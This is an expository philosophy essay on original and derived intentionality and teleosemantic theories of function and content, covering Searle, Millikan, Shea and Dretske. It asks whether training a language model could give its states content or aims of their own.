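# Derived intentionality: whether selection or training can give artefacts intentions of their own

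## Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at it. A belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about a city in Indiana, the lines on a street map are about the streets, and the needle of a car's fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank. Speaks (2007) gives these examples in *Intentionality* and adds the name "Zeus", which has intentionality even though no Zeus exists, because it purports to be about someone. The modern use of the word goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that every mental phenomenon has an object and no physical phenomenon does. Maps and fuel gauges seem to be counterexamples. The usual defence is that their intentionality is derived from the people who make and read them, so that a map is about South Bend because of what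 those people think and want, while thoughts seem to have original intentionality, which they don't get from anything else.

Artefacts used to be easy to classify as having only derived intentionality. But engineers now build systems whose inner workings nobody wrote. Training shaped them, somewhat as natural selection and learning shaped brains. Several philosophers hold that thoughts are about things because of this kind of history. If they are right, a trained machine might also have some original intentionality, and possibly aims of its own. Otherwise, its sentences, however fluent, may have only derived intentionality, as a fuel gauge's readings do.

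A state's content is what it is about. The content of a belief is the condition under which the belief is true, and the content of a desire or an intention is the condition that would satisfy it. The belief that the door is shut and the intention to shut it both concern a shut door, but the belief is descriptive because it has to fit the world, while the intention is directive because it has to make the world fit it.

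### Intentionality and intending

The similarity between the words "intention" and "intentionality" causes a lot of confusion. An intention is a state of being set on doing something, and it guides and coordinates action. It has intentionality, since nobody can intend without intending something, but so do beliefs, hopes, fears and hatreds. Speaks remarks that intentions are no more essential to intentionality than any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word "intentionality" to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets, a comparison that doesn't imply a plan.

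Confusing intentionality with intention leads to mistakes about artefacts. A fuel gauge has intentionality of a sort but intends nothing, so proving that some state of a machine is about something would not settle whether the machine intends anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point against Grindrod, who applied the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of language to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and concluded that their words have truth conditions. The paper correctly objects that, even if they do, it does not follow that the models do anything intentionally. But it also concludes that there is no strong evidence of either intentionality or agency in such systems. The objection to Grindrod supports only the part about agency, because it gives no reason to doubt that the words are about things.

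Someone might still argue that intentionality and intentions are connected. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), words mean something only when a speaker has certain intentions, at least implicit ones, about what to refer to or communicate; without them, nothing would settle what an ambiguous expression means. On that view, a machine with no intentions produces no meaning. This is a substantive claim about language that other philosophers dispute, and it needs an argument beyond the similarity of the two words.

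### Original, derived and as-if

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) divided ascriptions of intentionality into three classes, and most later writers start from this division even when they reject it.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026), a paper on whether language models can bear moral responsibility, gives the example of a person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks, "There is a dog in the yard." The thought is true if a dog is there and false if not, and it has that content however anyone else interprets it. A state like this has original intentionality, which means that it is about something and does not get its content from anyone's interpretation or purpose.

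A sentence, by contrast, has derived intentionality. Searle's example in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) is the French "j'ai grand soif", which means "I am very thirsty". It is literally true that the sentence means this, but the same sounds might have meant something else or nothing. They mean what they do because French speakers use them to express what they think and feel.

Searle also describes as-if intentionality, which in his view is no kind of intentionality at all. For example, one can describe water running downhill as trying to reach the bottom, seeking the line of least resistance, and calculating the size of the rocks and the angle of the slope, but the water only behaves as if it had intentionality. An artefact can be described in terms of both derived and as-if intentionality at once. The "22°C" on a thermometer's display has derived content because people built the device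 to tell them the temperature, while for Searle the remark that a thermostat "perceives" the cold is only a manner of speaking.

Searle calls original intentionality "intrinsic", a word he admitted is misleading. The moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth, so a reader may suppose that intrinsic intentionality likewise involves no relation to anything outside the mind. Searle said he meant only that the intentionality is real, rather than as-if or derived. "Original" is the better term because it leaves room for the possibility that a state's content depends entirely on its relation to events long past and not on any interpreter.

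Searle argues that unless we distinguish real from as-if intentionality, everything becomes mental. A dropped stone falls according to the formula $S = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, and so behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a rule to get there. This argument works well against anyone who would count every regularity in behaviour as a desire, but it is weaker against a theory with a stricter test that attributes intentionality to frogs but not to stones. Searle concedes that we may not know what to say about grasshoppers and fleas. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further and denies that any intentionality is original, including the human kind.

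### Searle's case against computers

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that computers have only derived intentionality. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although this was not stated in the story. Some researchers thought the program literally understood the story.

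Searle replies with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which shapes to hand out in response to the shapes he receives. The rules are so good that people outside mistake his answers for a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands no Chinese, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

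Searle argues that a computer has "a syntax but no semantics". It handles symbols by their shape, regardless of what they stand for. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", it prints "4", but the 4 means four only to the people who wrote the program and the people who read the screen. He thinks we are tempted to attribute understanding to computers because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we describe them in the words we use for ourselves.

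In the same paper, Searle answered objections he had met at many universities. One was that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still know no Chinese. Another proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that a man inside the robot could do the computer's work without knowing that some symbols came from the camera and others drove the motors, and he would understand no more than before.

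Searle's conclusion is narrower than its reputation, since he claimed only that a program is never sufficient by itself for thought. He believed that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers could think. The example most directly shows that the man fails to understand. It takes a further step to conclude that no state anywhere in the process is about anything, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* makes a similar complaint about Searle's move from understanding to intentionality. The story also leaves out where the rule book came from, which is a large omission for anyone who thinks that content depends on how a system came to be as it is. Searle would presumably reply, as he did about the robot, that a history adds nothing the man could understand, but such a person would dispute whether the man's understanding is the right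 test.

### The regress of interpretation

Papineau (2016) explains in *Teleosemantics* why interpretation cannot be the source of all meaning. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" is a row of marks that has a truth condition because English speakers interpret it in a certain way. The most natural view is that they interpret it by connecting it with a state of mind, the thought that Elvis once visited Paris. But that thought is an arrangement of neurons, as physical as the marks, so its truth condition needs explaining too. If some further state of mind interprets the neurons, the same question arises about that state, and so on without end.

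So if anything is about anything, it seems that some states must have content that does not come from an interpreter. But the regress does not show that these states are conscious, or that they belong to humans or even to living things.

Many philosophers stop the regress at consciousness, holding that a conscious thought simply presents the world as being a certain way. Searle roughly agrees, and argues at length in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that no state is genuinely intentional unless it could in principle become conscious. Papineau disagrees because he thinks states with the same conscious character could have represented something else or nothing. He stops the regress at function, so that a state is about, roughly, whatever condition its biological function requires it to deal with. On Searle's view, a machine's history is irrelevant unless it produces something capable of consciousness,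 whereas on Papineau's view that history could be what matters most.

"Function" here means purpose, as in "the heart's function is to pump blood". In mathematics and computing, the word also means a mapping from inputs to outputs, and every neural network is a function in that sense, whether or not it has a purpose.

A theory that explains original intentionality by appeal to purpose cannot rely on purposes that come from a designer's intentions. A computer's trackpad, for example, is for moving the cursor because a designer meant it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that relying on functions of this kind would be circular, because it would explain aboutness by the designer's intentions, which are themselves about something. If all of a machine's functions come from its makers' intentions, then so does any content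 those functions fix, and the machine's intentionality is derived, like a map's.

### How training works

Whether the makers' minds are the only source of a machine's intentionality depends partly on how the machine was made. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a neural network as layers of simple units, with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a fixed formula to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Changing the weights changes the output the network produces for a given input. A large model has billions of weights, far too many for anyone to choose by hand.

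Training chooses them. The engineers pick a quantity, the loss, that measures how badly the network did on an example. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is one weight, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the size of the step. The procedure repeats this across an enormous number of examples.

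For a language model, the examples come from text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "To be or not to be" and the model is predicting the last word. The loss is about 2.3 if the model gives "be" a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if it gives "be" a probability of 0.9. This stage, called pretraining, may use trillions of words. The resulting system continues text very well but follows instructions badly.

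Further training turns the model into a chatbot. Engineers first train it on sample conversations, then on feedback, where people rank alternative responses and training shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. The feedback stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training raises a score, called the reward, instead of lowering the loss. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training target is the loss that training lowers or the reward that it raises. People may then use the finished system for something quite different, such as teaching French, and that use is its deployment function.

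Like Searle, Keshet concludes that the system's apparent intentionality is "derived rather than intrinsic", because next-token prediction rewards a grasp of statistical regularities in language, regardless of truth or meaning. The weak point is the step from the training target to the trained system. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, in which people infer that a system only predicts tokens because it was trained to lower prediction error. The measure used to train a system need not fully describe what the system does. The inference also ignores later stages of training. Keshet writes that sampling, the random choice of a token from the model's probabilities, plays no part in training, which is true of pretraining but false of reinforcement learning, where the reward scores the model's own sampled answers. These objections don't prove that a language model has original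 content, but they mean that the training loss alone can't rule it out. Keshet therefore has to rely on Searle's arguments and on the related worry that a system trained on text only ever connects symbols with other symbols.

Searle's formula fits a trained network less well than it fitted Schank's program. Schank's team wrote their restaurant scripts and knew what each symbol was to stand for, but nobody decided what a given pattern of activity inside a language model stands for. Researchers who suspect that a pattern tracks, say, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural have to find out by experiment. The sentences the model produces have at least derived meaning, because English speakers read them. Most of the patterns inside have no readers. They may be about nothing, like the water, or they may have content that no interpreter gave them.

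One question is whether a trained system can have content of its own, meaning states that are true or false, satisfied or unsatisfied, independently of any reader. A second is whether it can have aims of its own that are not just those of its makers or users. Having content would not settle whether it has aims, since a system might have states about grammar, weather or chess positions without being set on bringing anything about. Intentions, at least, do require content, so a machine with intentions of its own would also need content of its own.

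## How a history of selection gives something a function

With every beat, the heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its function and the noise is only a side effect. A theory of function has to explain this difference and also allow for malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor calls it diseased. A thing's function therefore can't just be what it does or can do. Malfunction matters especially to anyone who, like Papineau, hopes to explain aboutness by function, because beliefs can be false and intentions can fail.

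Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, describes a further puzzle. Giving a thing's function seems to explain why the thing is there, as when we say that people have hearts because hearts pump blood. But a heart has to exist before it can pump, so a later effect seems to explain an earlier cause. Artefacts don't raise this puzzle, because carmakers fit windscreen wipers foreseeing that they will clear the water. Thomas Aquinas concluded that natural things must also have a mind behind them, directing them as an archer directs an arrow. Immanuel Kant held, at least in some passages, that biologists may study organisms as if someone had made them for a purpose, but may not explain them by that purpose. Neither view can help explain original intentionality, because Aquinas presupposes a mind and Kant treats natural functions as a useful fiction.

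### Wright's analysis and the leaking hose

In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed an unusually short analysis. Z is the function of X when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart's presence results in pumping, and pumping explains why hearts are there. Earlier hearts pumped, which kept animals alive long enough to have offspring that inherited hearts. The heart's presence also results in noise, but the noise doesn't explain why there are hearts. Past pumping explains today's hearts, so no effect comes before its cause. Wright did not insist on this historical reading of "because". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, complains that Wright never explains how else a thing's effects could account for its presence. Most of Wright's successors mention the past explicitly.

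The analysis also separates functions from lucky benefits. Noses hold up spectacles, but that isn't why people have noses. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, gives a subtler example from the biologist Richard Levins. Fruit flies that develop in the heat grow faster and end up smaller, apparently as an unavoidable result of their chemistry. Larger flies survive dry conditions better. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool places dry, so the flies are large where large size helps them survive. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same chemistry makes the flies small where small size is dangerous. The Middle Eastern flies benefit from the way their chemistry adjusts their size to the humidity, but Godfrey-Smith denies that this is its function, because they would have had the same chemistry anyway.

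Wright's conditions are too easy to meet. Christopher Boorse (1976) imagined a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Every scientist who comes to seal it passes out, so the leak stays. This meets both conditions, because the leak is there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a consequence of the leak. Yet nobody would call knocking people out the leak's function. Boorse made the same point with obesity, which can keep a person sedentary and so maintain itself. Godfrey-Smith adapts the idea to a small rock in a fast stream, which stays put only because it is holding up a larger rock.

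### Selected effects

Many philosophers answered Boorse by requiring that functions come from selection. On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there. Among the ancestors of today's animals, those whose hearts pumped well left more descendants than those whose hearts pumped badly, so the genes for better hearts spread. The leak has no such history. It persisted without rivals, so, as Garson puts it, it isn't there because it was better than something else at knocking out scientists.

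The requirement also deals with an awkward case. Suppose a doctor hears something odd in a patient's heartbeat and treats the problem in time. The noise has helped keep that heart in existence, so it seems to have acquired a function on Wright's conditions. On the selected-effects theory it hasn't, because selection did not favour hearts for alerting doctors.

Malfunction is now easy to explain. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because of what ancestral hearts did, and damage doesn't change that history. The theory also doesn't require most items of a kind to succeed. Millikan observes that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Attracting mates is still its function, because past displays that succeeded explain why animals continue to display.

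The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on teleological theories of content stresses that the norms of function and malfunction are descriptive. If a heart has the function of pumping, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything, or that pumping is good. Saying that a heart is malfunctioning therefore doesn't imply that it is failing in a duty.

A common objection is that William Harvey knew nothing of natural selection when he discovered, in the seventeenth century, that the heart's function is to circulate the blood. He can therefore hardly have meant that selection had favoured hearts for circulating it. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, and is not an analysis of what people have in mind when they use the word "function". People could recognise water before they knew its composition, and Harvey could likewise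 recognise a function without knowing what functions are.

Another objection is that traits can lose their functions. Some cave fish have remnants of eyes partly because their ancestors used eyes to see, but biologists regard these remnants as functionless leftovers, not malfunctioning eyes. The usual remedy is to count only recent selection. Paul Griffiths, for example, counts selection over the most recent period long enough that a useless trait would probably have shrunk. This also allows functions to change. Feathers may have spread at first because they attracted mates, and stayed because they kept animals warm or helped them fly. But "recent" is vague, and critics complain that nobody can test exactly when a function begins or ends.

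A newer dispute is about how often selection gives a simple answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that a trait may be helpful when rare and harmful when common, or may change the environment that selects it. In such cases, "it spread because it did Z" can leave out much of the explanation. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is smaller if populations usually settle into a stable balance, and Garson replied that we need only cite a recent or partial contribution to state a trait's function. Garson's reply seems right as a defence of the theory, but it means that a trait's function explains less about the trait than the example of the heart suggests.

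Millikan accepts that if scattered molecules happened to form an exact copy of a living person, the copy's heart would not have the function of pumping blood, and its scratching where it itched would have no purpose, because neither would have the right history. She compares the copy to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She argues that in reality nothing so well organised for survival appears without a history of selection. Complex organisation is therefore good evidence of function, as the red of litmus paper is good evidence of acid, but it is not what gives something a function. This is a fair defence if the aim is to find out what actual functions have in common, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a heart keeping someone alive obviously has a function, wherever it came from.

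### Role functions

The philosopher Robert Cummins published a rival theory in 1975 that makes no use of history. On this theory, a part's role function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. To explain how an animal gets oxygen to its tissues, a physiologist divides the task among the parts: the lungs take oxygen in, the blood carries it and the heart pumps the blood. The physiologist can then divide the heart's job among its valves and chambers. This requires only an understanding of how the system works now, so an accidental double's heart would have the same role function as anyone else's.

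The drawback of role functions is that they are everywhere. In Millikan's example, clouds have the role function of making rain in the cycle that keeps the soil moist, although clouds are not for anything. A part of a diseased body can have a role function in causing death. A thing's role functions depend on which capacity the investigator wants to explain.

Malfunction is a more serious problem for Cummins's theory. If a part's function is something it does or can do, then a part that can't do it doesn't have that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers. If the heart can't circulate enough blood to sustain life, then on this theory it merely lacks the function of doing so. Cummins accepts this and denies that a theory of function has to account for malfunction.

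Godfrey-Smith thinks that Cummins gives up too soon. He suggests that a part malfunctions when other parts of its kind do something that helps explain the capacities of the whole system, and it can't. This works for hearts, since most hearts pump. But Millikan asks what makes the broken part one of that kind. Similarity is not enough, because a piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one. Similarity isn't necessary either, because a can opener built on an entirely new principle may still be a can opener even if it resembles no earlier one and doesn't work. The comparison with other parts also fails when most members of the kind fail, as mating displays may. So on Godfrey-Smith's proposal, a part with a role function can malfunction only if there are enough working examples of its kind and some independent way of sorting things into kinds.

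Godfrey-Smith and Millikan both conclude that biology needs both notions of function, because they are used to explain different things. The fatty myelin sheath around a nerve fibre makes signals travel efficiently. Someone who calls this its function may be explaining why myelin exists or how the brain carries out some complicated task, and one explanation can be true without the other. An engineer who works out what a component of a trained network contributes to its output has found a role function, but needs a further argument to show that the component is there because of that contribution.

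### How new things get functions

Selection can only favour what has already existed, but organisms constantly produce new things, such as new thoughts and antibodies to new diseases. Millikan's theory accounts for these by distinguishing two kinds of what she calls proper function.

An item has a direct proper function when it is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy, and exists because those earlier items did a certain thing. Pumping is a direct proper function of the heart. An item has a derived proper function when it is produced by a device that normally performs its own function by producing such items. The item's function then comes from the device's function.

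Millikan's standard example is the chameleon. In the example, the animal changes colour for camouflage, though real chameleons often do so to signal to one another or to control their temperature.

1. Ancestral chameleons had a mechanism that matched their skin to their surroundings. Predators overlooked them, so they survived and passed the mechanism on.
2. The mechanism in a living chameleon therefore has the direct proper function of matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on, so that predators don't see it.
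3. This chameleon now climbs onto a surface unlike any that a chameleon has ever sat on, and its skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has no ancestors, so it has no direct function.
4. But the mechanism does its job by producing patterns that match. So this new pattern has the derived proper function of matching this particular surface and hiding this chameleon here.

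Suppose the mechanism goes wrong, perhaps because the light is odd, and the chameleon turns bright green on a brown branch. The green skin still has the derived function of matching brown, but fails to perform it. Millikan considers this possibility important. A device working in abnormal conditions may produce something that cannot perform its function but still has that function.

How specific a derived function is depends on the function of its producer. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) contrasts two kinds of learning. Human infants look preferentially at faces and learn to tell people apart by them. If this ability evolved for keeping track of individuals, then an infant's newly learned ability to recognise a particular aunt has the quite specific derived function of tracking that aunt. Classical conditioning, by which an animal comes to associate a sound with food,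 say, has a far more general evolutionary function, which is to pick up something useful that goes with patterns in what the animal senses. A newly learned association therefore has only a vague derived function, at least until the animal starts to act on it.

"Derived" means something different here than in "derived intentionality", which comes from people's minds. The chameleon's pattern gets its derived function from the mechanism that produced it, which no mind designed or interprets. So a state whose function is derived in Millikan's sense could still have original intentionality.

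A mind does play a part in giving tools their functions. Garson notes that a new invention has its function from the start, when there are no earlier copies for anything like selection to act on. Some philosophers reply that inventors imagine alternatives and keep the best, which is a sort of selection. Others, including Godfrey-Smith, deny that a theory of biological functions has to cover artefacts. Millikan can apply the same two-part definition to both. She holds that the proper function of an intention is to bring about what is intended. Someone who intends to make a can opener normally fulfils that intention by making one. The can opener is then the product of something with a function, as the chameleon's pattern is, and has the derived proper function of opening cans, even if it is the first of its kind and never opens a can.

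A tool can have both kinds of proper function. Screwdrivers have the direct function of turning screws because people kept copying them for their ability to do that. A particular screwdriver may also have a derived function that comes from its user's purpose, such as driving one particular screw or levering the lid off a tin of paint. Similarly, the purposes of a trained system's makers might differ from any function its training gave it.

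Millikan traces the functions of intentions back to natural selection, through the evolved systems that produce them. This keeps this account of tools from being circular, as it would be if it explained all intentionality by functions and all functions by intentions. Even so, a tool has its function only through somebody's intention.

### Selection without offspring

Boorse's example of the leaking hose persuaded many philosophers to require lineages, in which later items are copies of earlier ones. Godfrey-Smith accepts this requirement for biology but points out a drawback. Dretske was mainly interested in learning within a single lifetime, where an animal's brain recruits an internal state to control a movement because of what that state indicates about the surroundings. This fits Wright's formula well, since the state has its place in the brain because of what it does. But the state need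 not be a copy of earlier states that did the same thing, so requiring lineages seems likely to exclude some learning along with the leaking hose. The state could get a derived function from the evolved learning mechanism, but as Shea's example of conditioning shows, that function might be too vague to be of much use.

Garson avoids this problem in later work by arguing that selection does not require reproduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It only requires differential retention, which means that some things last while others don't because of a difference in what they do. This seems to happen in the brain. A developing brain forms more connections between nerve cells than it keeps, and activity helps to determine which ones survive. A surviving connection leaves no offspring, but it outlasted its rivals because of what it did. On Garson's generalised selected-effects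 theory, it can therefore have a new function without inheriting one from an evolved mechanism. The theory still includes every function that comes from ordinary natural selection, and it still excludes the leak, which did not outlast any rivals.

If lasting longer than other things is enough to give something a function, rocks may qualify. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves better, yet resisting the waves is not the function of their hardness. Garson therefore restricts functions to members of a population, meaning things that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Nerve connections meet this condition because they compete, and the success of one can displace another. Rocks do not, because a hard rock's survival generally makes no difference to the soft rock beside it. The restriction gives the right answer in both cases, but it is less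 obvious why competition should turn a mere effect into a function, and the restriction may be an ad hoc way to exclude rocks.

Shea takes a different approach and gives a list instead of a formula, on the grounds that any single condition as broad as Wright's will probably let in too much. In his theory, an output of a system is a stabilised function if producing it has systematically contributed to at least one of three things:

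- the evolutionary success of systems that produce it, which includes success through cultural transmission;
- the system's own disposition to produce it, through learning;
- the system's own survival, provided that the system is an organism.

The bacterium *E. coli* shows how an organism's own survival can give its behaviour a function. It swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This often gets it out of danger. One reason a particular bacterium is still alive is that it tumbled in the past, so getting away from harm is a stabilised function of that individual, whatever its ancestors did. The leaking hose and the rock in the stream also help to maintain themselves, but neither is an organism.

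For learning, Shea describes experiments in which people wear prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees. When they reach for a target, they miss at first by nearly that much. They adjust over repeated attempts until they hit the target again, and when the goggles come off they miss in the opposite direction and have to readjust. The effects of earlier reaches explain how they reach now. The feedback need not be anything that evolution prepared people to seek. In another experiment, people gained 100 points for touching one circle on a screen and lost 100 for touching another that overlapped it, and they learned to aim accordingly. Touching the rewarding area became a stabilised function because it earned points, whatever the reason people care about points.

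Stabilised functions can therefore conflict with biological ones. A rat can learn to press a lever that sends electricity directly to the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce, and may harm its chances of both, but on Shea's theory getting the stimulation has become a function of the rat's behaviour. A single lucky accident doesn't give an output a function, because the contribution has to be systematic. A habit picked up just by watching others, with no feedback, doesn't get a stabilised function through learning either, although it may have one through cultural evolution.

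Shea groups natural selection, learning and survival together because they tend to accompany robust behaviour, which brings about the same outcome from different starting points and in different circumstances. A squirrel after the nuts in a bird feeder, for example, copes with wind, thin branches and a "squirrel-proof" collar, and if it falls off it can start again from the ground. Shea calls an outcome a task function when it is both robust and stabilised by one of these processes, and he thinks that such functions are the ones that help to explain why some internal states are about things.

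Deliberate design can also give a system task functions, but Shea keeps these separate from the ones that come from stabilisation. Someone could build a robot that finds its way to a power source from many starting points and then uses the energy to blow itself up. The robot would do this robustly without any history of stabilisation, and its function would come entirely from its designer's mind.

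Shea applies the condition about survival only to organisms but puts no such limit on evolution or learning, so his definition does not rule out a machine that learns from feedback. This leaves open whether gradient descent is the right kind of learning. Garson's theory would also require something in the machine to compete.

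## How functions fix what a state is about

If selection or learning can give a state a function, it might also give the state its content. Philosophers call theories that explain content in this way teleosemantic. Their main attraction is that they allow for mistakes, which are hard to explain by causes and correlations alone.

### Why a correlation can't be mistaken

The number of rings in a tree's trunk correlates with the tree's age, and smoke correlates with fire. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, give these as examples of natural correlations, which let people learn about one thing from another. Smoke that doesn't come from fire has an unusual cause, but it isn't false or mistaken.

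The simplest way to explain content through such relations would be to say that a state represents cats if and only if it is always caused by cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Joan, who believes that a cat is nearby because of a small fox. Joan is wrong, but since a fox caused her state, the state can't mean "cat" on this proposal. At best it means "cat or small fox", which makes her belief true. Every potential error would widen the content in the same way, so no belief could be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content.

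It doesn't help to look for whatever correlates best with the state. As Shea points out, for any state $R$ and any two conditions $C_1$ and $C_2$,

$$P(C_1 \text{ or } C_2 \mid R) \;\ge\; P(C_1 \mid R)$$

Given Joan's state, "cat or small fox" is at least as probable as "cat", and "cat, small fox or cushion" is at least as probable as "cat or small fox". Adding alternatives never lowers the probability, so the vaguest content is always at least as probable as any more specific one.

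Functions help because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does. Papineau's example is the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They respond to the leopard call by running into the trees, to the eagle call by looking up, and to the snake call by looking down. Suppose that the monkeys give the eagle call on the slightest excuse, so that clouds and aeroplanes cause most eagle calls. (Papineau does not claim that they really do.) Selection could easily favour such monkeys, because missing an eagle can be fatal, while a false alarm wastes only a glance. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up benefits a monkey only when there is an eagle, and this benefit explains why monkeys respond to the call as they do.

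Papineau's general recipe has four steps:

1. A mechanism, the consumer, responds to a state R with some behaviour B.
2. The consumer has the function of achieving an end E.
3. B leads to E provided that a condition C obtains.
4. R therefore represents C, and it is true when C obtains and false when it doesn't.

The consumer can be another animal, as with the alarm calls, or part of the same animal's brain. It doesn't have to understand anything, and this is how Papineau stops the regress of interpretation. A monkey that looks up has in a sense interpreted the call, but it does this by acting, without first having a thought that would itself need interpreting.

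Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that evolved signals can guide behaviour well or badly, but deny that this makes them true or false. They argue that adding a function to a correlation does not produce a truth condition. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's version of the theory doesn't start from correlation. In that version, the receiver's job determines what a signal should correspond to. They compare car headlights that come on when a sensor signals that the light has faded. If the road stays dark because the signal didn't match the actual light, the signal is at fault, and we can say exactly what it should have matched. Designers give headlights their functions, but the same holds when selection has shaped a signal and its receiver to work together. This shows that signals can be right or wrong in a definite way. Hutto and Myin could still say that truth requires more, but they would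 have to explain what is missing.

False beliefs can be useful. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens on a pool halfway there. Its belief led it to water only by luck, so the belief did not perform its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Healthy people's inflated view of their own social standing is a harder case. If this view persists because it makes people more enterprising, it has a function that it performs only when it is false. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, and that its content depends only on the function of guiding people towards whatever they currently want. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100, confident of being popular, will get the money only if the belief is true. Papineau's answer is reasonable, but it means that some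 of a state's functions don't affect its content, so a theory needs a principled way to identify the ones that do.

### Four accounts of the frog

Philosophers usually compare these theories using the example of a frog that snaps at passing flies. The frog's visual system reacts to anything suitably small, dark and moving, so the frog also snaps at a pellet on a wire. The brain state that triggers the snap could be about a fly, about food, or just about something small, dark and moving. Whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet depends on which of these the state is about.

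The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of indication, on which a state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and, given certain background conditions, $P(C \mid R) = 1$. Because a state can't indicate what isn't so, indication alone can't account for error. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. If the frog's state has the function of indicating flies, then, on this view, it means "fly", and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

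In 1986 Dretske described a difficulty with this proposal. Certain ocean bacteria thrive only where there is little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the safety of the sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. If the magnets' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, they have misrepresented its location. But perhaps their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly. The frog's state similarly indicates flies only by way of patterns of light on the retina.

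Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearer signals that its state could be about instead. A frog with a single inborn way of detecting flies fails this test, so by Dretske's 1986 standard its state has no definite content. The requirement seems too strict, because it also casts doubt on whether inborn human perception has definite content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dretske later appeared to drop it as a general condition. He still held that learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

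Millikan requires only that a state has corresponded to what it is about often enough for the state's consumer to benefit, even if the correspondence was never guaranteed. In the frog, the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that aim and flick the tongue. Their function is to feed the frog, because that is how they helped ancestral frogs survive. When they succeeded, there was food where the tongue landed, and this food, rather than the light on the retina, nourished the frogs. So the state is about the food and means roughly "frog food there, now", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

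Millikan also requires signals to belong to a system in which differences between signals correspond to differences in what they are about. A honeybee's dance, for example, varies with the direction and distance of the nectar it has found. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. Even a dance that no bee has performed before has a meaning, because the system as a whole gives it a derived function.

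Food in the right place is not enough to feed a frog, however, because the fly must also be free of disease and there must be no crow nearby. Karen Neander objected that the frog's state should therefore mean something absurdly detailed, such as "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of matching such a detailed condition only if something reaching the frog's eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This is a good reply, but it makes the content depend partly on what the frog can detect, not only on what the consumer needs.

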